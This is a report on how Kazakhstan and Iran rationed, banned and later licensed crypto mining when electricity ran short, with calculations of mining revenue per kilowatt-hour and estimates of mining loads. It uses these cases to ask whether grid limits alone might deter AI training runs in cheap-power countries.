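# Crypto-mining crackdowns in power-short countries, and whether grid limits would also shut out AI training

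## Crypto mining, cheap electricity and the question about AI training

Crypto mining means running specialised computers day and night to earn newly issued cryptocurrency, most often Bitcoin. Electricity is the largest running cost, so mining firms look for places with cheap power and loose rules. Between 2018 and 2026, several such places attracted large numbers of machines, ran short of power and then forced the miners out. They include Kazakhstan, Iran, Kosovo and Abkhazia, a Black Sea territory that broke away from Georgia. In this report, a cheap-power refuge is any place that energy-intensive computing moves to for its cheap power and loose rules.

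The mining crackdowns are relevant to AI because its developers also need a great deal of electricity, and some may want to train models where the rules are loose. Other states can press a host government to turn these developers away, using sanctions, export controls, treaty demands, or diplomatic and financial leverage. But the governments that cracked down on mining seem to have acted largely because of blackouts and public anger at home. If a power shortage is enough to make a government refuse AI training too, other states need to apply less pressure.

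### What a mining machine does

Bitcoin is a shared ledger of payments with no central keeper. About every ten minutes, one miner adds a new batch of transactions, called a block, and receives new coins plus users' fees. To add a block, the miner's machine has to find a number that gives a result below a threshold when a fixed formula combines it with the block's contents. There is no shortcut, so the machine guesses repeatedly. Each guess is a hash, and the number of guesses per second is the hash rate. A terahash is a trillion guesses, a petahash is a thousand trillion and an exahash is a million trillion.

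The Bitcoin software resets the threshold every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving at the same pace however many machines are running. New machines therefore add almost nothing to the total supply of coins and only change how the miners divide it.

Miners first used ordinary computers and, from late 2010, graphics processors. In 2013 manufacturers released chips built only for mining, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry. An ASIC miner can only make the guesses that mining requires, so it cannot train an AI model or do any other useful work.

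A miner's guess earns the same in Siberia as in Texas, so once a firm owns its machines, the price of power is almost the only thing about a location that affects its profit. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed mining firms and found that electricity made up over 80% of their cash operating expenses.

Moving is easy for the same reason. The machines are small boxes that need power, cooling and a modest internet connection, and they don't have to be near customers. The asset manager CoinShares estimates that a mining site costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, against $8 million to $15 million for an AI site (Frances, 2026, in *Bitcoin News Today*). Some miners use containers instead of buildings. If a site with power is waiting, a firm can ship its machines there and have them earning again within weeks. It can also sell them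 to someone who has such a site. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) describes a dealer that advertises used machines the buyer can leave running in Paraguay or Texas.

### What a kilowatt-hour earns

A kilowatt is a rate of electricity use, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a one-kilowatt load uses in an hour. Grid operators use units a thousand times larger, the megawatt (MW) and the megawatt-hour (MWh). A price of 5 cents per kWh equals $50 per MWh.

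Miners quote their income as hashprice, the dollars that one petahash per second of computing earns in a day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* multiplies the coins and fees in each block by the number of blocks per day and the price of Bitcoin, then divides by the hash rate of the whole network. No single miner controls any of these. On 30 November 2026 CoinLab calculated a hashprice of about $25.7.

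The other figure a miner needs is the machine's efficiency, in joules per terahash (J/TH), where a lower number is better. A machine that uses 20 joules for each terahash draws 20 kilowatts for each petahash per second, because a petahash is a thousand terahashes and a joule per second is a watt. Over a day that comes to 24 × 20 = 480 kWh. In general:

revenue per kWh = hashprice ÷ (24 × efficiency in J/TH)

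At a hashprice of $25.7 and an efficiency of 20 J/TH, a miner earns 25.7 ÷ 480, or about 5.4 cents, per kWh used. Twenty is a fair figure for the average machine. Preliminary Cambridge estimates in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) imply annual consumption of about 190 million MWh at the end of 2025, which works out to roughly 20 J/TH for a network running at somewhat over 1,000 exahashes per second. COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026) puts the newest machines at 9 to 12 J/TH, while an older model such as the Antminer S19 Pro needs about 30.

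The table applies the formula to a new, an average and an old machine at the hashprice of 30 November 2026. The last three columns show how many cents of revenue per kWh are left after paying for electricity.

| Efficiency | Revenue per kWh | Power at 3 cents | Power at 5 cents | Power at 8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 J/TH | 10.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 20 J/TH | 5.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
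| 30 J/TH | 3.6 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 |

The old machine covers its power bill only where electricity costs less than about 3.6 cents per kWh. The average machine covers its bill comfortably at 3 cents and barely at 5 cents, and loses money at 8 cents. A 100 MW site filled with average machines brings in about $128,500 a day and spends $72,000 of it on power at 3 cents, while at 8 cents the power bill is $192,000. These figures exclude rent, repairs and the machines themselves. Firms in the Cambridge survey reported a median of $45 per MWh for electricity and $55.5 with other costs included, so at this hashprice a typical firm with average machines would cover its power bill but not its full costs.

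Hashprice varies a good deal, and the break-even power price moves with it. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Dips as Difficulty Tops 100 Trillion for First Time* (2024) reported that an S19 Pro was earning just under $60 per MWh in November 2024. Two years later the same machine earned about $36. On 1 October 2026 hashprice was $40.24, according to the German investors' article *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), which put the average machine's break-even power price at 8.4 cents then and 5.4 cents two months later. Such a fall drives miners out without any government order. Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins* reported in November 2026 that many miners had unplugged machines and that the network's hash rate was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual fall since 2021.

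### Peak demand, subsidised tariffs and rationing

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. This is hardest at peak demand, the highest load the grid has to meet, which usually comes on a winter evening or a summer afternoon. A country can generate plenty of energy (MWh) over a year and still be short of power (MW) for a few dozen hours. Most users' demand rises and falls with the time of day, but a mine draws the same power at three in the morning as at six in the evening, so its whole load adds to the peak.

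Miners answer that they can switch off whenever the grid is short of power. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) quotes an industry view that mines can power down instantly, which AI sites cannot yet do. The Dutch economist Alex de Vries disputes that miners would want to. In *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe* (Tully, 2022), he says that miners earn most by running all the time and have "absolutely no incentive to shut down in peak periods".

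The formula suggests both can be right at different times. At the hashprice of November 2026, an average machine on 5-cent power gives up less than half a cent for each kWh it leaves unused. In the 2021 boom, hashprice rose above $100, according to ABC Money's *Bitcoin Miner Profitability Crashes To Post-Halving Low* (2026). At $100, a 30 J/TH machine on 3-cent power would have given up about 11 cents per kWh. Miners were therefore least willing to stop when they were crowding into new countries.

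Low prices often come from a subsidised tariff, a rate that the state or its utility holds below the cost of supply, usually to help households or local industry. If power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply and sells for 2, a 100 MW mine costs the public $96,000 a day, and the miner can take the proceeds abroad as Bitcoin. Governments try to prevent this by licensing miners, which involves registering them and metering them separately. Unlicensed miners hide, or take subsidised or unpaid power.

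When electricity runs short, the grid operator or the government can ration it by ordering limits or cuts to the supply of chosen users. Rationing can start with refusing new customers rather than disconnecting existing ones. Tully reports that in December 2021 Iceland's national power company, Landsvirkjun, stopped accepting requests for electricity from new crypto miners, while shortages had also forced cuts to the country's established industries.

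### China's ban and the machines it sent abroad

China hosted about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019. Its share was already falling sharply before the government ordered miners to stop in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) recorded a 38% drop in the network's total hash rate that month, roughly equal to China's remaining share, so Chinese miners had apparently switched off at about the same time.

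Network hash rate reached its low on 27 June and had nearly recovered by late December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Between the end of April and the end of August, the United States' share of the hash rate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Tully cites an estimate that 90,000 machines went from China to Kazakhstan in a few months. Grid operators in the places that received the machines had not planned for them, and the machines arrived faster than anyone can build a power station.

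### How Cambridge estimates each country's share

Anyone can estimate the network's total hash rate from how quickly miners find blocks, but the blocks don't show where the machines are. To estimate their locations, researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance used data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and split the rewards. Each miner connects to the pool's server over the internet from an IP address, a number that usually indicates a country.

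According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each participating pool sorts its hash rate by country and sends Cambridge the averages, without the miners' IP addresses. Cambridge checks and combines the figures, then assumes that miners outside the sample are spread across countries in the same way. Between September 2019 and January 2022, the sample covered 32% to 38% of the network, and pools once headquartered in China dominated it.

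Miners can defeat the method with a virtual private network or a proxy, which routes their traffic through another computer and shows that computer's address instead of theirs. In the August 2021 data, Ireland had 4.68% of world mining and Germany 4.48%, though Cambridge knew of little or no mining in either. China's recorded share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then was 22.29% in September. Nobody could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. Cambridge thinks many Chinese miners had probably carried on behind foreign addresses until they felt safe enough to use local ones.

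That explanation also makes the migration figures less reliable. The June collapse was real, since it shows in the total, which does not depend on addresses. But some of the hash rate that reappeared over the summer, and that the map placed in other countries, may never have left China. The shipments to Kazakhstan and the United States did happen, but their size is less certain than the precise percentages suggest. Protos' *Bitcoin miners overload Kazakhstan’s electricity grid, forcing rations*, citing the same Cambridge index, gives Kazakhstan 21.9% for August 2021, while Rauchs gives 18.1%.

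Cambridge argues that masking does only moderate harm in normal times, because routing through a distant server slows the connection and costs the miner some revenue. It makes an exception for sudden shocks, and a crackdown is one. A country's share may therefore drop after a ban because machines were shut down, moved abroad or hidden. It can also drop while the country's mining grows. Canada's hash rate rose slightly between August 2021 and January 2022, but its share fell from 9.55% to 6.48% because the rest of the network grew faster. Where available, power-station data, police seizures and electricity consumption are useful checks.

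### Would the same limits shut out AI training?

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. Large numbers of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, which is a reason to put them in one place. In a split training run, developers spread the work over several sites that exchange results over a network.

To a grid operator, an AI training site looks much like a crypto mine. Both are large, steady loads that arrive quickly and do not drop at the evening peak. If governments expelled miners because the power ran out, without outside pressure, they might expel AI training for the same reason. On that view, a poor grid is itself a barrier, and a developer looking for a refuge with cheap power would find few that could host it for a full training run.

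The comparison with mining may fail for several reasons. An AI site costs many times more per megawatt than a mine, so its owner has more reason to bargain, pay a higher tariff, or build or contract power plants dedicated to the site. A government that saw miners as a nuisance may value an AI industry. A training run split across several sites might need only a modest supply at each one. On the other hand, Frances notes that mining tolerates interruptions that AI work does not, so a few weeks of rationing that a miner could wait out might ruin a training schedule.

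Whether grid limits would also shut out AI training depends largely on what ran short in the mining cases, who decided to cut the miners off, where the machines went, whether the closure lasted and whether other states were involved. The first case is Kazakhstan, which took in more of China's machines than its grid could supply.

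## Kazakhstan: from mining boom to rationed power

Kazakhstan had spare coal power when crypto-mining firms began arriving in 2017, because industry had shrunk after the collapse of the Soviet Union. That decline also left empty industrial buildings around Ekibastuz, a coal town in the north-east. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023), a reporter's account from the region, describes a crypto mine outside the town, owned by a company called Enegix, that draws 150 MW at full load, five times the peak demand of Ekibastuz itself.

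State policy helped the miners, partly by accident. Astana Hub, a technology park with tax breaks for data centres, accepted about 100 mining-related businesses, which could then import their equipment duty-free. Parliament legalised mining in 2020. The digital development minister forecast investment of 500 billion tenge ($1.2 billion) in mining by 2025, according to bne IntelliNews. Miners could not legally exchange bitcoins for ordinary money in the country, so firms such as Enegix mostly hosted machines for foreign clients, and the coins went to wallets abroad.

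Some miners paid $0.0023 per kWh for power, according to the Pulitzer Center account. That is about one tenge at the exchange rate in PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021). It can hardly be the full price for a miner on the national grid, because transmission alone cost 2.4 to 2.8 tenge per kWh, according to the 2021 annual *Operational Report* of KEGOC, the state-owned grid operator. The reported price may be a new charge on mining, which was one tenge per kWh.

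Unlicensed miners, called "grey" miners in Kazakhstan, hid their machines inside other businesses. Some allegedly took electricity that the state subsidised for manufacturers. The activist Arman Shuraev claimed that Qaz Carbon, a ferroalloy company in a free economic zone, was using at least three times the power such a plant should need because it housed a secret crypto mine. A company lawyer denied this, but a worker told a reporter that the machines had been there until a few months earlier.

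### Rationing in the autumn of 2021

After China's ban in mid-2021, miners trucked and flew containers of machines into Kazakhstan. On 30 September the energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, said electricity consumption had risen by 7% in a year, compared with the usual 2% or so. He linked the rise to mining and proposed limiting supply to 1 MW per mining farm and 100 MW for the whole sector, bne IntelliNews reported. Registered miners alone were using about 600 MW, so that cap would have closed most of the legal industry. Gkritsi (2022), in *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, describes the 100 MW limit as applying only to new mines, which would have been much milder.

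Miners were already losing power by then. Didar Bekbauov, co-founder of the mining company Xive, told Forkast in October that one of its farms in the south, which made up almost half of the company's operations, had been without electricity for three weeks. KEGOC (2021) reported that on 5 October the operator cut supply to two regional networks by a total of 106 MW and to Enegix by 68 MW because all three were taking more than they had scheduled.

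Nine days later the grid, which had no reserve, lost more than 1,000 MW of generation. KEGOC (2021) reported that one 500 MW unit failed at each of two Ekibastuz stations, GRES-1 and GRES-2, and that a boiler fault at a third plant removed another 150 MW. Press reports described a broader failure, saying that three coal-fired power plants had shut down. KEGOC feared that Kazakhstan would draw too much power from Russia and overload the cross-border lines, so it again limited customers who were exceeding their schedules.

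At the end of October the government changed the rules so that miners would lose power before anyone else. KEGOC could now reduce a miner's scheduled supply whenever electricity or generating capacity ran short, and it enforced this through the companies that sold the power. A generator that ignored KEGOC's instructions for about a week would lose its income from the capacity market, which pays plants for being available. A supplier that sold to grey miners had to return the proceeds.

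On 10 November, the Energy Ministry announced that lawful miners would not face restrictions or disconnection as long as they did not compromise the country's energy security, according to Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan Won’t Restrict Electricity to Lawful Crypto Miners, Minister Says* (2021). That exception applied for most of the winter. KEGOC withheld 83 million kWh from miners in October, 202 million in November and 200 million in December, which averaged about 110 MW, 280 MW and 270 MW over each month. By November, the cuts equalled nearly half the registered load.

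### How much power the miners used

Officials never settled on a figure for the mining load. KEGOC published some of the main estimates in *Regarding the current situation in the Unified Power System of Kazakhstan* (2021) and in its annual report. The others are government statements reported in the Pulitzer Center account and in McGregor's *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (2021), and local estimates collected in Khodjayev's *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* (2023).

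| Estimate | Licensed or registered (MW) | Unlicensed (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEGOC, November 2021 | about 600 | 300–400 | 900–1,000 |
| KEGOC, annual report for 2021 | over 1,000 | left out | over 1,000 |
| Government, in McGregor | about 600 (KEGOC's figure) | up to twice the registered load | up to 1,800 |
| Pulitzer Center | over 600 | over 1,000 at its peak | over 1,600 |
| Local estimates, in Khodjayev | about 500 | about 1,000 | over 1,500 |

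KEGOC, the national grid operator, gave inconsistent accounts of mining's power demand. Its November 2021 estimate of about 1,000 MW included grey miners, but its annual report gave the same total without them. A rough check is possible from the number of machines, which a miners' association estimated at up to 250,000 in 2021. At one Ekibastuz mine, 10,500 machines drew 35 MW, or 3.3 kW each. At that rate, 250,000 machines would have needed about 830 MW.

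National consumption provides another check. The Government of Kazakhstan's briefing note on the power sector, *О проблемах теплоэнергетики в Казахстане* (2022), put consumption for 2021 at 113.89 billion kWh, up 6.1% on 2020. Normal growth of 2% would explain 2.1 billion kWh of the roughly 6.5 billion kWh increase. The other 4.4 billion kWh is about what a 1,000 MW load uses in six months, and the miners from China arrived around mid-2021.

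A total near 1,000 MW therefore fits the evidence best. The estimates of 1,500 MW or more can be right only if much of the grey load was already running before 2021. Licensed miners and the officials who had welcomed them had a motive to exaggerate the grey share, but hidden mines certainly existed. KEGOC (2021) reports that in November 2021 inspectors found containers of mining machines near a substation outside the capital, at a site whose owner had declared a load of 0.3 MW.

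### Miners, failing plants and a weak line

Kazakhstan generated 114.4 billion kWh in 2021, slightly more than it used, but it was short of power for a few hours at a time, mainly in the evening. At the peak on 10 November, KEGOC recorded consumption of 14,838 MW against generation of 14,265 MW, and the remaining 573 MW flowed in from Russia.

In 2021 KEGOC bought 1.27 billion kWh from Russia to cover unplanned hourly shortfalls and sold the same amount back at other hours. It paid 17.48 tenge per kWh and received 5.58, so the exchanges had a net cost of about 15 billion tenge, or $35 million at the exchange rate PwC used.

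On that November evening, 1,150 MW of power plant capacity was out of service for emergency repairs. Before rationing, the mines could draw 900 to 1,000 MW. The country would probably have met its own peak demand if either the plants had been running or the mines had been shut off.

Emergency turbine stoppages rose from 27,191 hours in 2020 to 44,366 in 2021, according to KEGOC's annual report. Two 500 MW units at Ekibastuz that stopped for maintenance in November 2021 had run for 12,304 and 25,968 hours without it, when the standard was 6,570 hours a year. The second unit had gone the equivalent of almost three years of continuous running, so its operator had been postponing the work since long before China's ban. In February 2022 the government counted 20.1 GW of available capacity but only about 15 GW in working order. The gap of about 5 GW was roughly five times the likely mining load,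 although part of it was wind and solar power, which planners left out of the balance.

Miners may also have contributed to the breakdowns. Samruk-Energy, the state energy company, reported that GRES-1 generated 23.4% more electricity between January and October 2021 than in the same months of 2020, and GRES-2 generated 53.7% more. Plants that run this hard have fewer chances to stop for repairs. Mining was a large part of the extra demand, though low output in 2020 could also explain some of the increase at GRES-2.

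Geography made the shortage worse. Most of the coal plants are in the north, but demand was growing fastest in the south, by 11.8% in the first nine months of 2021, compared with 5.8% in the north. A 500-kilovolt line carries power between the two, and by October its evening flow exceeded the permitted limit. A mine in Ekibastuz used power close to where it was generated, but one near Almaty, the largest city in the south, added to the load on the line. McGregor reported that Xive closed its southern farm in November for this reason. Bekbauov said some operators were leaving for Russia and the United States.

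The Zhambyl power station in the south had a large reserve in early November, but suppliers had not bought its output in time and took unscheduled power from the grid instead. KEGOC blamed this, not mining, for the local power cuts that month. Two more Zhambyl units came into service between November and January, adding 330 MW, according to Government of Kazakhstan (2022).

Consumption figures support the Energy Ministry's claim that miners were the main reason demand had grown, but they do not establish that miners were the main reason for the shortage. KEGOC (2021) attributed the shortage to both mining and the rising number of plant emergencies. A better-maintained grid could have absorbed 1,000 MW of new load in the north, even if not in the south. But the miners arrived within months, too quickly for repairs or new lines to be ready.

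### The unrest of January 2022

In January 2022 a demonstration against rising fuel prices grew into nationwide protests over living standards, corruption and the lasting influence of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. The official death toll was 238. During the unrest the government shut down the internet, which also stopped the country's crypto mines. *Crypto miners face an unfriendly world* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) cites independent estimates that this cut worldwide bitcoin production by 12%.

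Some accounts say electricity shortages played a large part in the unrest. Forkast wrote of deadly street violence over energy shortages, and Khodjayev reports a view that the lack of power was a major cause of the tension before the protests. The evidence for this is weak. The protests began over the price of fuel, not power cuts, and "energy" can refer to either. Khodjayev cites no protester or survey to support the link. Even the Pulitzer Center account, which is highly critical of mining, says power cuts "weren't the main cause" and treats them as one of many failures that had eroded trust in the government. Local blackouts the previous autumn probably added to the anger, but nothing suggests that the protests depended on them.

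The unrest's effect on mining is clearer than any role mining played in causing it. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev needed to show that he was breaking with Nazarbayev's circle, and some of the grey mines belonged to people connected with it. Businesses that had relied on political protection lost it within weeks.

### Zero supply from 24 January

On 21 January KEGOC told 196 generating, transmission and trading companies in a memo that it was cancelling all planned supply to miners from 24 January until midnight on 31 January. A KEGOC spokeswoman confirmed the cut-off in Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). The head of the miners' association said supply had already stopped on 17 January, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*.

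A blackout hit the region on 25 January, the day after the official cut-off began. *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022), by the grid operator KEGOC, traces it to a short circuit at a power station in Uzbekistan, whose grid pulled in power from Kazakhstan and overloaded the north–south line. Automatic protection separated southern Kazakhstan from the rest of the country's grid. Customers using about 1,800 MW lost power for up to four hours, while local plants kept supplying about 1,500 MW, which suggests that more than half of the south's power had been coming through the line.

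KEGOC did not attribute the blackout to miners, and licensed miners had already been off the grid for at least a day. In *Депутатский запрос* (Parliament of Kazakhstan, 2022), members of parliament blamed systematic overloading of the line and a lack of power plants that could adjust their output quickly. Southern mines had helped overload the line in the autumn, but they did not cause this failure.

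KEGOC extended the cut-off to 7 February, according to ForkLog's *Power outages for miners in Kazakhstan extended for another week*. Many miners waited, expecting to be reconnected, but most never regained a regular supply of domestic power. No foreign government appears to have asked for the cut-off. Russia sold Kazakhstan the electricity that covered its deficit, and later supplied some of the miners who stayed.

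### Where the miners went

On 8 February Tokayev ordered officials to find the unlicensed mines. More than 100 closed that spring, some by force and others voluntarily after the state's Financial Monitoring Agency began investigating. The agency listed Nazarbayev's brother Bolat among the owners whose mines had shut down. Licensed firms suffered too when Astana Hub expelled about 100 mining-related companies, some of which received bills for the import taxes they had avoided.

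Almost all the foreign miners left. The co-founder of BigBlock Datacenter, a mining group, told the Pulitzer Center reporter that his company had driven its machines to Siberia, and that Russian customs had seized those of many others who tried the same. BTC.kz, a local firm, was dismantling a 35 MW mine in October 2022 and had cut its staff from 70 to 30. Enegix kept running on electricity imported from Russia, but only at weekends and from midnight to 8 a.m., about half the hours in a week. Some grey miners reportedly moved their machines elsewhere in the country and hid them again.

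Kazakhstan's share of the world hash rate fell sharply. Published figures suggest a drop of about two-thirds, though they do not form a single series. Figures for the peak in the second half of 2021 range from 18.1% to 21.9% and refer to different months or editions of the data, and masked addresses add to the uncertainty. For the period after the cut-off, Khodjayev gives 6.4%, an estimate by the analyst Daniel Batten that is not part of Cambridge's index. The drop in share does not show how far electricity use fell.

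### The Ekibastuz heating failure

In late November 2022, with temperatures near −30 °C, Ekibastuz lost much of its heating and power. Repairs took weeks, and at least 17 apartment buildings still had no heat after the power returned. Most crypto mines around the town had closed by then, but Khodjayev repeats an allegation from the Kazakh news site Exclusive.kz that mining helped cause the failure. According to Exclusive.kz, the local heating utility had diverted some of its plant's capacity to mining cryptocurrency, and journalists had found a mining farm on the utility's property in April.

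The claim remains unproven. It rests partly on accounts from anonymous employees, and the presence of a farm on the site in April does not prove that machines were running in November or that they diverted anything the boilers needed. Worn-out equipment is a simpler explanation. The government had said in October that about 65% of regional power networks were in poor condition, and the Energy Ministry had warned of difficulties at the heating plant in the spring.

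### The 2023 law

The government decided to license mining instead of banning it. Tokayev had complained in November 2021 that Kazakhstan was the world's second-largest bitcoin miner but received practically no financial return. He responded with the Law on Digital Assets, which he signed on 6 February 2023 and which took effect on 1 April. The law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023) allows only local companies and entrepreneurs to mine. It gives them three-year licences of two types, one for owners of mining data centres and one for miners who place machines in someone else's. Miners must work through accredited pools, which keep their equipment in Kazakhstan and report earnings to the tax authorities. Miners who sell coins inside the country must sell at least half of them through exchanges licensed by Astana's financial centre.

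Under the law, the energy authorities set quotas for miners. A licensed miner must install automatic meters and stay within its quota, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023). JURIST's *How Kazakhstan’s New Digital Asset Law Could Pave the Way* (2023) lists imports, renewable energy and a miner's own generation among the permitted sources of power. Ordinary domestic plants may sell miners only surplus power, by auction. Miners can therefore buy from these plants when other users leave capacity idle, mostly at night, but have no claim on that capacity at the evening peak.

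Miners also pay a tax on each kilowatt-hour, which is harder to avoid than a tax on profits because the state can read the meter. The rate was 1 tenge when the tax began in January 2022. By September 2026 it was 2 tenge for power from the national grid and 1 tenge for power that miners generated themselves, according to Profit.kz's *Майнеры Казахстана попросили отменить налог, который принес бюджету миллиарды*. Officials can check the meters against the pools' reports on coins, since a miner who earns far more than its metered electricity could produce must be getting power somewhere else.

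### Licensed mining grows again

The same Profit.kz article reports that Kazakhstan had 76 licensed miners, five accredited pools and about 470,000 registered machines in September 2026. Mining taxes brought in 9 billion tenge in 2023, 9.9 billion in 2024 and 22.4 billion in 2025.

If all the 2025 revenue came from a charge of 2 tenge per kWh, miners used 11.2 billion kWh, an average load of nearly 1,300 MW. That would be about twice the registered load in 2021, and more than the roughly 1,000 MW that licensed and grey miners together probably used then. The true load could be well below this, because the receipts may include arrears or other taxes and many registered machines may be idle. Even so, the legal industry is probably at least as large as it was before the cut-off. Kazakhstan's global standing has fallen because mining has grown elsewhere. International studies ranked it only among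 the top ten countries in late 2025, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan explores new energy sources for cryptocurrency mining*.

Kazakhstan still runs short of power in the evenings and buys expensive electricity from Russia, and for several weeks in the summer of 2026 it generated less than it consumed. But miners' power sources have changed, and so has what they pay the state for power. A presidential decree lets oil and gas fields generate off-grid electricity for miners from gas that the state does not need, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *President Signs Decree “On Measures to Stimulate and Develop the Digital Assets*.

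### Strategic mining and the 300 MW quota

In July 2026 the government went further and offered a few large miners ten-year contracts for power from the domestic grid. The new rules for "strategic mining" took effect on 28 July and set aside 300 MW from Ekibastuz GRES-1, one of the two stations that lost a unit in October 2021. Kemelova (2026) explains in *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* that an approved miner may buy directly from the plant at no more than the plant's capped tariff. These caps range nationally from 1.46 to 56.63 tenge per kWh, depending on the producer.

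In return, the miner gives part of its coins to a national crypto reserve. Each month it subtracts the cost of its electricity and delivery from the coins it has mined and hands over 10% of the rest, according to Profit.kz's *Некоторым криптомайнерам в РК придется отдавать 10% добычи в Национальный крипторезерв* (2026).

The state's income from this depends heavily on the price of bitcoin. At the hashprice of November 2026, an average machine earns 5.4 cents per kWh. If power costs 3 cents including delivery, 2.4 cents remain, of which the reserve receives 0.24 cents, or about $6 million a year for 300 MW running continuously. With power at 5 cents, the reserve would get about $1 million, and above 5.4 cents it would get nothing. More efficient machines would bring in more, but the state has committed the electricity for ten years without knowing how much it will receive.

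Few companies can qualify, because an applicant has to own a mining data centre of at least 150 MW at a single address, with no debts on its mandatory payments and no claims against its property. Enegix's mine at Ekibastuz is only just large enough, and the quota would supply two such sites at full load. A commission that includes the Energy Ministry and KEGOC, the grid operator that cut miners off in 2022, examines each application and checks that enough of the quota remains.

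The quota is small beside a winter peak of around 17,000 MW, but it is more than half the deficit that KEGOC had to cover from Russia on 10 November 2021. The shortage led Kazakhstan to cut miners off within days, but the government offered them new contracts before the shortage had ended, once they could pay in a form it wanted. In September 2026 the miners' association called on the government to abolish the charge per kilowatt-hour and replace the quotas with the ordinary terms that other wholesale customers have.

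## Iran: seasonal bans and unlicensed mining

Iran began licensing crypto mines in 2019, four years before Kazakhstan's licensing law. Since 2021 it has repeatedly shut the licensed mines when electricity ran short. But most miners had no licence, and most of these seem to have kept mining through the first summer ban.

### Subsidised power and sanctions

The Iranian state sells energy at home for far less than it is worth abroad, so miners can buy cheap electricity and sell their coins at world prices. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, describes this margin as the main attraction of unlicensed mining.

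Sanctions gave Iranians another reason to mine. They limited the country's access to foreign currency, but a miner can pay for power in rials and receive bitcoin, which can be sold abroad without using an Iranian bank. TechCentral reported in May 2021 that the analytics firm Elliptic said the combination of subsidised power and sanctions had made Iran a major mining base, with about 4.5% of the world total.

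The income was smaller than some Iranians believed. In January 2021 the reformist activist Mohammad-Taghi Karrubi wrote that mining could earn billions of dollars, far more than oil exports under sanctions, according to Iran International's *Cryptocurrency Mining Blamed For Electricity Outages in Iran*. The Bitcoin network was then issuing about 900 coins a day, and at $30,000 each, 4.5% of them would have been worth about $440 million a year.

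Sanctions made mining attractive in Iran, but they also kept out investment that might have eased the power shortages. Sykes (2021), in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*, noted that reviving the 2015 nuclear deal would have let foreign companies invest in the power grid.

### Licences and the export price

Licensed miners had to register and pay Iran's export price for electricity, according to the Middle East Institute. By the summer of 2020, the government had cut their tariff by 47%. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, reports that miners sold coins to Iran's central bank and that Chinese investors built large farms in free-trade zones.

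The export price protected the subsidy, but it also gave miners a reason not to register. Anyone who could run machines on a household, farm or factory connection paid less than a licensed competitor, and mosques received free electricity. In mid-2019 officials blamed unregistered mines for a 7% jump in national electricity consumption. Mining is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since 7% of the roughly 60,000 MW that Iran could produce is 4,200 MW, more than the highest official estimate of the mining load in later years.

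### The blackouts of January 2021

Tehran had daily power cuts for two weeks in January 2021. Households were burning more gas for heating, which left less for power stations. Some stations switched to mazut, a heavy fuel oil, and its smoke caused smog in the big cities.

Tavanir, the state electricity company, responded by temporarily closing a joint Iranian-Chinese mine at Rafsanjan in the south-east. The mine had a licence and was reportedly drawing 175 MW, according to TRT World's *Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?*. Tavanir also announced inspectors had confiscated 45,000 machines that were using 95 MW of subsidised power.

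Omid Alavi, who runs a company serving miners, told TRT World that the government was using mining to distract from an old and badly run grid. Citing the Energy Ministry, he said mining took only 300 MW of the 60,000 MW produced. That is half a percent, but it would be more useful to compare mining's load with the shortfall, because even a small load can cause cuts when a grid has no spare capacity. Alavi's stronger evidence is that industrial zones also had to shut down, including a friend's cement factory, which suggests that closing the mines fell far short of covering the shortfall.

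### The summer ban and who obeyed it

On 26 May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani banned all crypto mining until 22 September. Blackouts had returned to major cities, and officials blamed mining, manufacturing and a drought that had reduced hydroelectric output. No foreign government appears to have asked for the ban.

Rouhani said about 85% of mining was unlicensed. Tavanir counted 50 licensed centres, which used 209 MW in total, an average of about 4.2 MW each. Tavanir knew where these centres were and could disconnect them.

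The research centre of Iran's parliament later judged that the ban had failed in practice. According to its report, summarised by Mehr News Agency, Iran's hash rate fell from 94.6 million terahashes per second on 30 April to 75.3 million on 1 August, almost six weeks after an order to cut off the farms. Both figures are far too high for a country with less than 5% of world mining, but the fall of about 20% can still be right if both are wrong by the same factor.

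A fall of that size is roughly what would happen if the licensed miners stopped and almost all the others kept going. On Rouhani's figures, closing every licensed farm would remove 15% of mining. The research centre put the load of the miners who kept going at less than 800 MW. Adding the 209 MW of licensed farms gives a total of about 1,000 MW, of which licensed farms made up 21%.

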